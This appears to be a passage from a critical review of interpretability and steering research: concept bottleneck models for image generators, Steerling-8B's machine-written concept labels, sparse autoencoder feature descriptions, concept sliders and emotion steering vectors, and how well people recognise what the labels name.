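The gains are large, but in every row, swapping the scores directly, as a user of the bottleneck would, failed more often than it worked. Reading the concepts was much more reliable. The CB-AE's scores agreed with separately trained classifiers in 72% to 90% of cases, depending on the generator and the pictures.

Those results rely on pseudo-labels from classifiers trained on labelled photographs. When CLIP labelled the faces for StyleGAN2 from the concept names alone, agreement fell from 86.0% to 67.3% (chance is 50%), and steerability by swapping fell by half, to 20.6%. With 128 labelled photographs, agreement was 76.1%. So a person who can offer only a word gets a much weaker label, and CLIP determines what the word means.

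Inserting the CB-AE worsened StyleGAN2's picture quality, raising its FID from 7.66 to 9.52, while the search left it almost unchanged at 7.67. Ismail and colleagues, who had the advantage of training the whole generator around the layer, reported a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.1. Their figures are for small CelebA pictures, so they aren't directly comparable with those for StyleGAN2.

The new method needs much less computing time. For StyleGAN2, Kulkarni and colleagues report 14 hours on a V100 graphics processor for the CB-AE and 6 for the controller, compared with 50 for the earlier method. For a diffusion model, the times are 29.5, 8.3 and 240 hours. In diffusion models, they switch the bottleneck on only for the last 40% of the noise scale, because before that the picture is too noisy for the encoder to recognise concepts. The labels therefore cannot control any features of the picture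 that are fixed before that point.

### What the crowd workers saw

All of these scores come from classifiers. To check them against human judgement, Kulkarni and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ten pictures at a time with the name of a concept, and asked them to click on every picture that matched it. Three workers judged each set of ten, for five cents a set. Workers had to be in the United States and have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. The pictures came from StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ, about 100 for each concept and method, and covered two concepts, "smiling" and "male/female".

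In one part, the researchers used the workers' clicks to check how the model had labelled each picture. In the other, they mixed pictures that lacked the concept with pictures in which they had switched it on, and counted how many of the altered pictures the workers accepted. Because the pictures were mixed, a worker couldn't do well by clicking on everything.

| Measure and concept | Method | Classifiers | People |
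|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, smiling | CB-AE | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Reading, smiling | Concept controller | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Reading, male/female | CB-AE | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| Reading, male/female | Concept controller | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| Steering, smiling | CB-AE, scores swapped | 65.9% | 77.3% |
| Steering, smiling | CB-AE, search | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Steering, smiling | Concept controller, search | 77.4% | 77.4% |
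| Steering, female | CB-AE, scores swapped | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Steering, female | CB-AE, search | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Steering, female | Concept controller, search | 26.9% | 19.9% |

The human figures are mostly close to the automatic ones, which Kulkarni and colleagues take as support for using classifiers in the rest of their tests. The largest gaps are about 11 percentage points for swapped smiles, where people were more lenient than the classifier, and 9 points for the controller's reading of smiles, where they were stricter. This comparison covers only totals, so people and classifiers may have disagreed about many individual pictures even where their figures are close.

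People saw a smile in nearly four out of five of the pictures the search altered, so it evidently did more than fool the encoder. Ordinary people do recognise the named attribute when the method works, but this was an easy test of recognition because the workers had the word in front of them and only had to say yes or no, rather than name what had changed.

The CB-AE's "male" or "female" label matched people's judgement 94% of the time, but when the concept was switched to "female", people judged only 18% of the resulting pictures to be female. These figures are the most useful warning for anyone designing a display, because someone who had seen the label classify faces correctly would reasonably expect the matching control to work, and it usually would not.

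The workers never saw or changed a concept score. The study therefore didn't test whether the labels would have helped them to predict the next picture, as in the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, or to correct a picture they didn't like. The workers also couldn't notice side effects, because they didn't see a face before and after the change. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a switch to "smiling" may also change hair colour and that the steerability measure doesn't count this. When they pushed concepts beyond the normal range, hair or skin colour sometimes changed as well.

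### Easy words and hard ones

"Smiling" is one of the easiest labels to judge. It shows in one part of the face, nearly everyone reads it the same way, and it is obvious when a face isn't smiling. Both research teams chose concepts that were easy to judge for their human checks. Kulkarni and colleagues call their two concepts easily recognisable. Ismail and colleagues had earlier altered 50 generated faces, inspected them themselves, and found that 87% matched the concepts they had set. They used "male" and "smiling" because they could judge these reliably by eye, and described "attractiveness" and "high cheekbones" as more subjective.

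"Attractive" is one of the eight face concepts behind the averages that Kulkarni and colleagues report. A classifier can learn it as easily as "smiling", because each photograph is labelled yes or no for both. But the label reflects what the people who labelled CelebA tended to find attractive, so a success on this concept means that the generator moved a face towards their taste. A user with different taste would see a control that doesn't match its name, even if the unit matched the CelebA labels perfectly. More training can't fix that, because there is no shared standard of attractiveness for the unit to match.

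Artistic style is also hard to judge, because people who don't know the painters have nothing to compare the pictures with. Ismail and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 155 concepts, consisting of styles, famous people and fictional characters, and showed examples of one scene in several styles. People who know the painters would probably agree about most of these pictures. In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of Vincent van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, in the training data. When they switched on "Thomas Kinkade", the model produced a picture in Van Gogh's style. They present the chart of concept probabilities as a way to catch such errors, since the picture visibly contradicts the label, but only a user who can tell the two painters apart would see the contradiction. Anyone could have caught another error, in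 which the same model drew full cups when the researchers switched on "empty".

### Concepts that automatic discovery misses

Instead of choosing words in advance, a designer could let software find the concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any one picture. Ideally, each unit in the list responds to one recognisable thing, which someone can then name. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the resulting units are the ones people want.

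An automatic tool labelled 65,536 units trained on the activations of CLIP's image encoder, giving each unit the word whose matching pictures best fitted the pictures that activated it. The units covered 96% of a standard set of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 62% of 3,000 common English words and 28% of 20,000. Some of these gaps are probably due to the test, since each unit gets only one word and many common words don't name anything visible. But the units also missed 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet, the set of photographs used to train them.

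Many of the units that were given a word were of little use. The researchers scored each unit on how well its word fitted and how well the unit steered LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. On both measures, only 19% were above average and 36% were below. When the researchers tested steering on UnCLIP, which generates new pictures from an existing one, 12% were above average on both.

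Their solution combines discovery with a bottleneck. They keep the best 30,000 or so discovered units, delete the rest, and train new units for the words on the user's list that are still missing, again using pseudo-labels from CLIP. In UnCLIP, the average label-fit score rose from 0.058 to 0.092, but the two steering scores rose by only about 2%. In LLaVA, the added units had the best label fit of all but steered somewhat less well than the discovered units they had kept. In one failure, the researchers turned up the new unit for "canine" and asked LLaVA what it saw in a blank white picture, or in no picture at all, and it answered "computer".

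No people took part in this evaluation. For UnCLIP, the steering score compares the generated picture with the photographs that activate the unit most, without using the unit's label. A unit labelled "staircase" that responded to banisters and produced banisters would therefore get a high score. A concept's usefulness for steering also didn't carry over from one model to the other. Among the 1,329 added concepts that LLaVA and UnCLIP shared, the correlation between the two models' steering scores was only 0.06.

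### Sliders and the words people type

Most people who adjust a generated picture by concept will use a slider, which doesn't need a bottleneck. *Concept Sliders* (2023) popularised sliders for diffusion models. Given a pair of opposite attributes, it trains a small set of extra weights that make the open generator Stable Diffusion more likely to draw one and less likely to draw the other. Moving the slider changes how strongly these weights apply. The method alters the model's weights instead of adding a vector to its activations, but the user sees a labelled slider either way.

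Moving a slider often changes more than its label suggests. In one comparison in *CompSlider* (2025), raising the older method's "age" slider added a hat to a picture of a man in the street. *CausalSliders* attributes such effects to associations that generators learn from their training pictures. An age slider should add wrinkles, because age causes them, but age also goes together with certain backgrounds and camera angles in those pictures, and the model learns those associations too. In CompSlider's evaluation, users compared two systems for smoothness and consistency, which doesn't test whether they would have known what each slider was for.

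A user also has to think of a word that the generator can act on. Adobe Research points out that inventing useful sliders takes a deep understanding of what a model can produce and change, which everyday users lack. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) respond in *SliderSpace* by extracting sliders from the model's own range of variation. *SliderEdit* (2025) instead turns each part of a typed editing instruction into a slider, without separate training for each concept.

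*SemanticSlider3D* (Wang, Niinuma and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users edit three-dimensional objects with a slider for any attribute they type. A language model writes one editing instruction for each extreme of the attribute, and an image model edits views of the object accordingly. The difference between the two sets of edited views gives the steering direction. The tool then spaces the slider positions by how different the results look, a technique the researchers adapted from AdaptiveSliders, an earlier image tool.

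Six graduate students in computer science or mechanical engineering, all with some experience of 3D design, tried the tool. The language model's instructions stayed close to the user's wording when the attribute was specific, but when it was vague, such as "futuristic looking", the model chose one concrete interpretation without notifying the user. Four participants switched from broad words to narrower ones and got results closer to what they wanted. Three found the positions of new points on the slider unpredictable, and two wanted to go past the 100% mark, one of them to make a sculpture more abstract than the tool allowed.

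One participant typed "strong" for a deer without a clear idea of what she expected. At the other end of the slider she found a very skinny deer, and realised that she had wanted to change its age. Trying words this way is slow because each slider took about 12 minutes to build. Wang and colleagues suggest showing users the two instructions before the tool starts, so that they can correct any misreading.

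## Steerling-8B: a language model with 33,732 machine-named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI models, had a language model write tens of thousands of concept labels in advance, instead of finding useful ones by typing words one at a time and waiting to see what each slider does. It then trained its own language model, Steerling-8B, with a concept bottleneck that has a unit for each label. When the company announced the first release in February 2026, it said that the model could trace any token it generates to "concepts a human can understand" (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Since June, invited users have been able to try the model on a platform called Clarity, which Plant and Guo present as a research preview in *Introducing Clarity* (2026). The technical report by Madsen and colleagues explains how the labels were produced and describes a study in which people judged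 some of them.

### How Atlas made the labels

The researchers built Atlas, a pipeline that derives concepts from text, after finding no suitable existing list. A dictionary of 40,000 frequent words left out ideas that take more than one word to express, and lists made for a single task, such as judging sentiment, were too narrow. Directions that software finds in a model's activations were also unsuitable, because they may not match anything a person would recognise.

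They sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code, and split them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open language model, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. The tags covered purpose and tone as well as subject. For example, a passage on the odds of finding a rare Pokémon had tags including "gaming", "shiny-mechanics", "informational-guide" and "neutral". This produced about 500 million tags, nearly 14 million of them distinct.

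Another program turned each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorted these lists into 80,000 groups. Tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in the same group. Mistral rated how well the tags in each group belonged together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 groups that scored too low. Mistral then read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining group and wrote a label of one to six words and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.

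The researchers added about 126 labels from their own lists: roughly 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 that they call alignment-relevant. Labels for how a text sounds, which matter most to someone designing a chatbot's personality, are therefore a tiny part of the vocabulary, while science labels make up 38% of it.

To label the whole training corpus, the researchers trained a small annotator model on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and ran it on about 11 billion. Its labels fit the text less closely than the original tags did. Mistral rated how present each tag or concept was in its chunk, from 1 for absent to 5 for central. The average was 3.62 for the tags, 3.50 for the concepts that replaced them, and 2.94 for the concepts that the annotator assigned to new chunks. People who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher than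 Mistral's. The researchers count even a rating of 2 as a success, although their rating instructions define it as a weak or tangential connection. Nearly all the labels meet that standard, but a typical label in the training data is only moderately related to its text.

### Splitting a word's score into parts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 hidden tokens, beginning with the one it can predict most confidently, instead of adding one token after another. For each position, the layers below the bottleneck produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The model scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying h, entry by entry, by that token's own list of weights and adding up the products. The higher the score, the more probable the token.

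The bottleneck splits h into three parts before this last step:

h = named part + unnamed part + residual.

A small network gives each of the 33,732 named concepts an activation between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each concept's vector by its activation and adds the results to get the named part. It computes the unnamed part the same way from 101,196 unlabeled units, and the residual is whatever remains. A concept with an activation near 0 contributes almost nothing, unlike in the image generators of Ismail and colleagues.

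Suppose that h has only two numbers, (3, 2), and that the weights for the word "bait" are (2, 1). The score for "bait" is then 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Suppose also that "fishing techniques" has an activation of 0.9 and the vector (2, 0), that "personal finance" has an activation of 0.1 and the vector (0, 3), and that the unnamed units add up to (1, 1.2). The score splits as follows:

| Part of h | Numbers | Contribution to the score for "bait" |
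|---|---|---|
| "Fishing techniques" | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| "Personal finance" | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| Unnamed units | (1, 1.2) | 3.2 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

The split is exact because the labelled terms are part of the calculation that produces the score. Removing the "fishing techniques" term at this step would lower the score for "bait" by exactly 3.6. There is no such guarantee for a concept vector computed from a finished model. But the exactness is not evidence that the names are accurate. The sum would still be correct if someone shuffled all 33,732 labels, because the residual is by definition what the other parts leave over. Madsen and colleagues draw a similar distinction with the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, so that its contribution to the score would be correct even though its label is incomplete.

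It is also unclear how much of an output the labels cover. The researchers report a "concept contribution" of 0.88 for the base model and 0.89 for the version that follows instructions, but this measure adds the named and unnamed parts. In the example above, the measure would be (3.9 + 3.2)/8, or 0.89, even though the named concepts supply less than half the score. Removing the residual would automatically raise the measure to 1. When the researchers tried this in a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept the residual.

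### Capability and scale

The base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, the newest from 2025, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, but took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train. The instruction-following version, which runs Clarity, averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five similar models.

These comparisons can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in training data and design. To measure this effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the bottleneck, using different amounts of computing power. They conclude that the bottleneck reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same with scale. Since the list of concepts stays the same length, the bottleneck's share of the parameters shrinks from 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to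 about 4% in Steerling-8B. They also found that their measures of interpretability improved with more computing power. One of these measures concerns the labels directly, but a language model does the scoring.

### Two rounds of human judgement

A language model can give a fluent name to a group of tags that have nothing meaningful in common, and that model or another may then approve the name. To rule this out, Madsen and colleagues asked people to judge the concepts from lists of typical words, ranked by lift. A word's lift is its frequency in chunks with the concept divided by its frequency in all chunks. For example, if "lure" makes up one word in 1,000 in chunks about fishing and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. The researchers left out words that occurred too rarely for the ratio to mean much.

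For the first round, the researchers sorted the concepts by subject, using the Library of Congress's classification of books. They picked ten concepts from each of the nine largest branches and another ten from the rest. Nine annotators saw only the word lists, without the labels, descriptions or source texts. They named each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 303 responses in all, with a median of three per concept.

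The average rating was 3.52. Annotators found a recognisable concept (a rating of 4 or 5) in 55% of responses, were undecided in 27%, and considered the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 53% of the concepts, everyone who rated the list agreed on whether it was coherent. These figures don't apply directly to the whole library, because science concepts make up more than a third of the library but at most a tenth of the sample. A list of technical terms may also look like noise to someone who doesn't know the field.

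In the second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. Each list came with the Atlas label, names that annotators had written in the first round, and two distractors. The distractors were the labels of two other concepts, one nearby in the subject classification and one with a similar meaning. In a few cases a deliberately vague filler replaced a missing human name. The names appeared in random order, without their sources, and nobody rated a name they had written themselves.

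| Source of the name | Mean fit (1–5) | Standard deviation | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas label | 3.98 | 1.04 | 205 |
| Human annotator | 3.50 | 1.17 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar meaning | 2.72 | 1.30 | 205 |
| Distractor from the same subject area | 2.08 | 1.11 | 205 |
| Vague filler | 1.62 | 1.06 | 8 |

Atlas labels received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for human names. In direct comparisons, the Atlas label had a 62% chance of beating a human name (95% confidence interval 58% to 66%). Atlas labels also scored higher in a statistical model that allowed for differences between annotators and between concepts. Their lead was 0.22 points for concepts whose word lists people had found least coherent, and just over 0.5 points for the others. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels name something real, since a model that invented plausible names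 should have done about equally well on every list.

The result is good evidence that people accept the labels as names for these word lists. It is weaker evidence that machines name concepts better than people do, because Mistral was given 50 to 100 tags for each group, while the annotators had only the list of words. The raters also saw the label, as did the workers who clicked on smiling faces for Kulkarni and colleagues. The first round was a harder test because people had to name the lists themselves. It could have shown how often their names expressed the same idea as Atlas's, but the researchers report only how coherent people found the lists.

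Madsen and colleagues don't say how they chose the 34 concepts from the original 100, which matters because the Atlas labels did better on coherent lists. All eight annotators rated the same 20 concepts, leaving only 45 ratings of Atlas labels for the other 14. The researchers also don't say who the annotators were, so we can't tell whether they resemble the people who would use such a model. They acknowledge that the study doesn't validate every concept, that some concepts need expert knowledge, and that people judged the names against word lists instead of full documents.

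### From the word lists to the model

The word lists describe the corpus that Atlas labelled. They would be the same if nobody had trained Steerling-8B, so the study can't show that the model's unit for "fishing techniques" has anything to do with fishing. To test whether a unit matches its label, Madsen and colleagues use a measure called known concept alignment. They multiply a concept's vector by the weights of every token in the vocabulary and list the tokens whose scores it raises most. A model judge then rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens represent the concept, given its label and description.

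The average score for a random sample of concepts was 3.73 after the main training, 3.77 after a further stage and 3.81 after instruction training. On the judge's scale, 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept but many are off topic, and 4 means they mostly represent it. An average of 3.8 could mean that nearly every label fits fairly well, or that four-fifths fit very well, averaging 4.5, while the rest don't fit at all. A user looking at the top few concepts for a reply would need to know which is true. Predictions for larger models are also uncertain, since one of the researchers' fitted curves levels off at 3.92 and another at the maximum of 5.

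The judge is Mistral again, the model that wrote the tags and labels. Its instructions describe each label as "human-assigned", which is false for nearly all of them. Madsen and colleagues argue that the human study supports using a model judge here, because people had endorsed labels on similar evidence. But those people saw typical words from the corpus, not the tokens that Steerling-8B's units promote. The later scores are also less independent of the training than the first. The main training did not reward a match between concepts and tokens, but in the next stage the researchers trained the model to produce a concept's high-lift words whenever they added its vector.

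Known concept alignment tests what a unit makes the model write. A chart of active concepts also depends on whether the unit responds to the right text, and there is little evidence that it does. The researchers report a concept loss, the average error in predicting which concepts occur in a chunk, of 0.002. A loss this low is easy to reach because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. The annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk in a test sample. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002.

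Steering gives more direct evidence of what the units do. The researchers steered the model by adding the vectors of 72 random concepts as it wrote, and Mistral scored the results from 0 to 2 for concept presence and for text quality. After the main training, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Prompting with the label and description instead scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. About a third of the concepts didn't activate at any steering strength. Training the model to respond to added vectors raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06.

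Turning a concept down caused a different problem. Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" suppressed words about publishing, but it also promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints", whose scores the concept normally lowers. The researchers solved this by reducing only the scores of words that the concept favours. A slider for such a label needs a similar correction, because reversing a concept's vector may not produce a meaningful opposite.

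No users took part in these tests. The report includes no experiment in which people predicted Steerling-8B's output from its active concepts or used the labels to correct it. The study with annotators therefore provides evidence about user recognition only for the word lists, and it doesn't measure legibility.

### Checking machine-written labels by hand

Most machine-written labels belong to features, the units that a sparse autoencoder finds in a trained model. A language model describes each feature based on the passages that activate it most. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching and checking these descriptions. The tool covers the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, with 16,384 features per layer and descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini.

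A user types a concept, and the tool finds features whose descriptions have a similar meaning. The search uses only the descriptions, so a mislabelled feature will turn up under the wrong word. The user can then compare the description with the feature's behaviour. A chart ranks passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match the description, so that passages ranked high on one measure and low on the other stand out. The user can also enter new text to see which words activate the feature, or steer the model with the feature and compare the outputs.

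In one demonstration, an expert examined a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The chart showed that a passage about a factory also activated it strongly. The feature responded largely to the word "plant", although steering with it produced text about gardens and vegetation. A list of typical words, like those in the Steerling-8B study, would probably have hidden this, because "plant" is spelled the same in both senses.

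Another expert searched for "superhero" and found a feature described as "references to superhero characters and their narratives". It responded to names such as Superman, and strong steering made the model name Dr. Strange as its favourite hero. A neighbouring feature also responded to superhero names, and the passages that activated it most were about heroic films. In further tests it responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that this second feature represented characters from entertainment franchises and the first represented heroes in general. Someone who had tested only Superman and Batman could have labelled either feature "superhero" and not expected the second to respond to Harry Potter.

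Descriptions based on what activates a unit can also miss what the unit does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Its automatic description doesn't mention "John". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to write descriptions and another to check them. The first describes an activation in free text, the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is close. This favours descriptions that carry information about the activation, but it doesn't explicitly reward them for being faithful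 or easy to understand.

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with twelve computer science students who had all taken part in language model research and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. Their average ratings for the tool's parts, workflow and ease of use ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. One student said that steering sometimes took several attempts before it showed anything useful.

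The results consist of these ratings and the students' comments. Li and colleagues don't report how many students found a suitable feature or noticed a misleading description, and no comparison group worked with the descriptions alone. They acknowledge that people new to the subject might have difficulties that these students didn't.

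## Emotion vectors judged by 190 readers

The annotators in the Steerling-8B study judged word lists, whereas Diallo and colleagues had people judge steered text. The researchers steered a language model towards six emotions, shuffled the replies, and asked people how much of each emotion they found in each reply. The instructions didn't name the emotion a reply was meant to express, so this was a harder test of recognition than asking people to click on pictures that match a given word.

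### Six vectors from Reddit comments

The vectors came from 53,994 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of the six emotions or as neutral. The researchers ran the comments through Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a variant of the open model Llama 3 that had responded better to steering than the standard version in early tests. At each layer they averaged the activations, m, for each category. The vector for anger is then

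v(anger) = m(anger) − [m(disgust) + m(fear) + m(joy) + m(sadness) + m(surprise) + m(neutral)] / 6.

This subtraction leaves in most of what two emotions have in common. Suppose one number in a layer averages 6 for both angry and disgusted comments and 0 for all the others. For anger, the average of the other six categories is 6/6 = 1, so subtracting it leaves a 5 in that position. The same is true for disgust. Steering towards one emotion will therefore also push the model partly towards the other.

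While the model wrote, the program added the vector at every layer, using eight strengths from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. In preliminary tests, strengths above 0.35 often made the text incoherent. The same strength would have a different effect if a program steered only one layer.

### The readers and their task

Diallo and colleagues recruited 227 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. All had English as their first language and no literacy difficulties. They first read five short accounts of emotional events and had to identify the main emotion in at least three. After excluding people who failed this test or finished suspiciously fast, the researchers had 190 readers, 70% of whom had a university degree. This group was probably better at reading emotion in text than the average chatbot user.

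Ten people read the replies to each of 19 prompts, which included requests to compare coffee with tea and to write a letter to one's parents. Each reader saw 48 replies to a single prompt in random order, one for each combination of emotion and strength. The six replies at strength 0 were identical. Readers rated every reply from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility, and were told to rate the emotion in the text, not their own reaction. Someone who reads dozens of versions of a reply may notice differences that a user who sees only one would miss.

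### Five emotions out of six

The table shows how strongly readers perceived the emotion each vector was named after. The reliability column gives the intraclass correlation for a single reader, which is 1 if readers give identical ratings and near 0 if their ratings are unrelated.

| Emotion | Labelled comments | Rating, unsteered | Rating at strength 0.35 | Reliability of one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
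| Disgust | 881 | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 814 | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 |
| Joy | 19,440 | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 |
| Sadness | 3,622 | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 |
| Anger | 5,682 | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 5,839 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 |

Readers perceived more of the intended emotion in five cases. Perceived joy started high because the model's ordinary replies were already cheerful, and it peaked at 4.63 at strength 0.30 before falling.

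The surprise vector didn't make the replies sound more surprised. A shortage of examples can't be the reason, because the vector came from seven times as many comments as the one for fear. As its strength rose, readers' ratings of joy fell from 2.54 to 0.90, and the quality of the writing dropped about as steeply as it did for disgust. A slider labelled "surprise" would therefore have made the replies less cheerful and harder to read.

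The abstract reports agreement between readers of 0.71 to 0.87, much higher than the figures in the table. Those values describe the average of ten readers and exclude surprise, which scored 0.28. The average is the right measure for deciding whether a vector works at all, but a person using a slider is a single reader, and single readers often disagreed about how sad or angry a reply was.

The abstract's effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear measure the effect of which emotion the researchers targeted. They are easy to mistake for effects of steering strength because they appear in a sentence about moderate strengths. The values for steering strength are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear. The measure, partial eta squared, is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained error. On the disgust scale, 0.616 mostly reflects that replies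 steered towards disgust seemed more disgusted than replies steered towards joy or fear.

Those smaller figures are not quite the right measure either, because they pool all six vectors. Turning up the disgust vector raises disgust ratings while turning up the joy vector lowers them, so the two effects partly cancel. The interaction between emotion and strength, which measures how differently the vectors behave as strength rises, is 0.238 for disgust and 0.179 for fear. The plain averages in the table are easier to interpret than any of these figures.

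### When anger looks like disgust

Readers often saw a related emotion as well as the intended one. At strength 0.35, replies steered towards anger scored 3.10 for anger and 2.68 for disgust. The disgust vector raised anger ratings from 1.00 to 3.09 at strength 0.30, and the fear vector roughly doubled sadness ratings. One would expect this if the vectors keep most of what related emotions share.

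Diallo and colleagues also scored the replies with DistilRoBERTa, a small model trained to classify emotion in English text. Under the anger vector, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Someone relying on the classifier alone would have renamed the vector "disgust". Readers still found slightly more anger than disgust, so for them "anger" was the slightly better label.

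Another problem is that, in the paper's examples, the anger and sadness vectors changed the story more than the tone. Diallo and colleagues describe style as how something is said, with the facts staying the same. Without steering, the model's account of a typical family day in the 1980s has bacon for breakfast, spaghetti for dinner and television in the evening. With the anger vector at 0.2, the family can't afford a washing machine and the children wear the same clothes every day. The sadness vector at 0.35 also produces a poor family whose children wear the same old clothes. A user who asked for an angrier version would probably not have expected a poorer family.

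One possible cause is that the comments differed in subject as well as emotion. If angry comments on Reddit are often about money, the anger vector will partly represent money. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such an imbalance can do. They started with a vector from the average of all categories to the average of the target category. This vector has the same direction as those of Diallo and colleagues and, with seven categories, is 6/7 as long.

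Xenos and colleagues computed vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a standard test of steering, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed set, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of the over-represented topic, and its steering score, assigned by a model judge, fell by 46%.

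Their remedy uses the other categories to identify what doesn't belong to the concept. For each category they compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its examples spread out from the common average in every direction. They then form

A = S(target) − r × average of S(other categories),

where r sets how heavily to penalise spread in the other categories. The directions in which A is largest are those where the target's examples spread out and the others' don't, and the method keeps only the part of the vector that lies in these directions. In the toy vector (3, 4), if the second number tracked the topic and varied widely in every category, the method would discard it and leave (3, 0). With the lopsided examples, this vector lost only 12% of its score.

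The correction might also help with surprise. In Gemma-2-9B, the three words that a plain difference-of-means vector for surprise favoured most were "wow", "trembling" and "prelude", while the top three for the corrected vector were "suddenly", "shocking" and "unexpectedly". These match the label better, but nobody asked readers whether the resulting text seemed surprised.

### The price of a stronger emotion

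Comprehensibility barely changed up to a strength of about 0.15. For disgust it went from 5.83 without steering to 5.70, and for fear from 5.79 to 5.69. Diallo and colleagues recommend roughly this strength as a compromise. But at 0.15 the emotion was noticeable on average but weak, with readers rating disgust at 1.98 and fear at 2.17 on a scale that goes up to 7.

Going further costs more for some emotions than for others:

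- At 0.25, fear reached 4.03 and comprehensibility was still 5.22.
- At 0.25, disgust reached 4.54, with comprehensibility down to 4.66.
- At 0.35, disgust had gained only another 0.32 points, while comprehensibility had dropped to 2.77.

Joy and sadness reduced quality only slightly, even at the top of the range. Giving all six sliders the same maximum would therefore make some too weak and others strong enough to produce nonsense.

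### How well automatic scores stand in for readers

Testing every slider on 190 people is expensive, so most researchers use automatic scores. Diallo and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.776 between their readers' ratings and the automatic scores, and conclude that such scores can replace human ratings. The correlations are for ratings of the emotions' intensity, though the abstract calls these "quality ratings". The correlations range from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust, and the mean without surprise is 0.90.

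Each correlation compares only eight pairs of averages, one pair for each strength, so it shows whether the two curves rise together. Like the crowd workers' totals for smiling faces, it reveals little about individual outputs. The correlation for anger was 0.758, even though the classifier detected much more disgust than anger in those texts.

A correlation also ignores differences in scale. At the highest strength, the classifier's scores for fear and disgust came close to their maximum of 1, while readers' average ratings never reached 5 out of 7. A designer who calibrated a slider with the classifier would believe that the model's text could not express more fear, even though readers' ratings were still well short of the maximum.

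The language model that wrote the replies also judged their comprehensibility. Its ratings began to fall at about the same strength as the readers' ratings did. The model was given a detailed definition of clarity and logical coherence, while the readers were given only the word "comprehensibility" and may have understood it in different ways.

Two other studies compared people and model judges on individual outputs. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce both text and pictures. They computed a vector in one medium, for instance from sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and used it to steer outputs in the other. A model judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, saw a steered and an unsteered output in random order and judged which was happier, for example. By this measure, an emotion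 vector from the other medium worked 95% as well on average as one from the same medium, so the vector for "happy" captures more than a tendency to use cheerful words.

To check the judge, three people reviewed each of 320 pairs, half of them texts and half pictures, and the researchers took the majority answer. Agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

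κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

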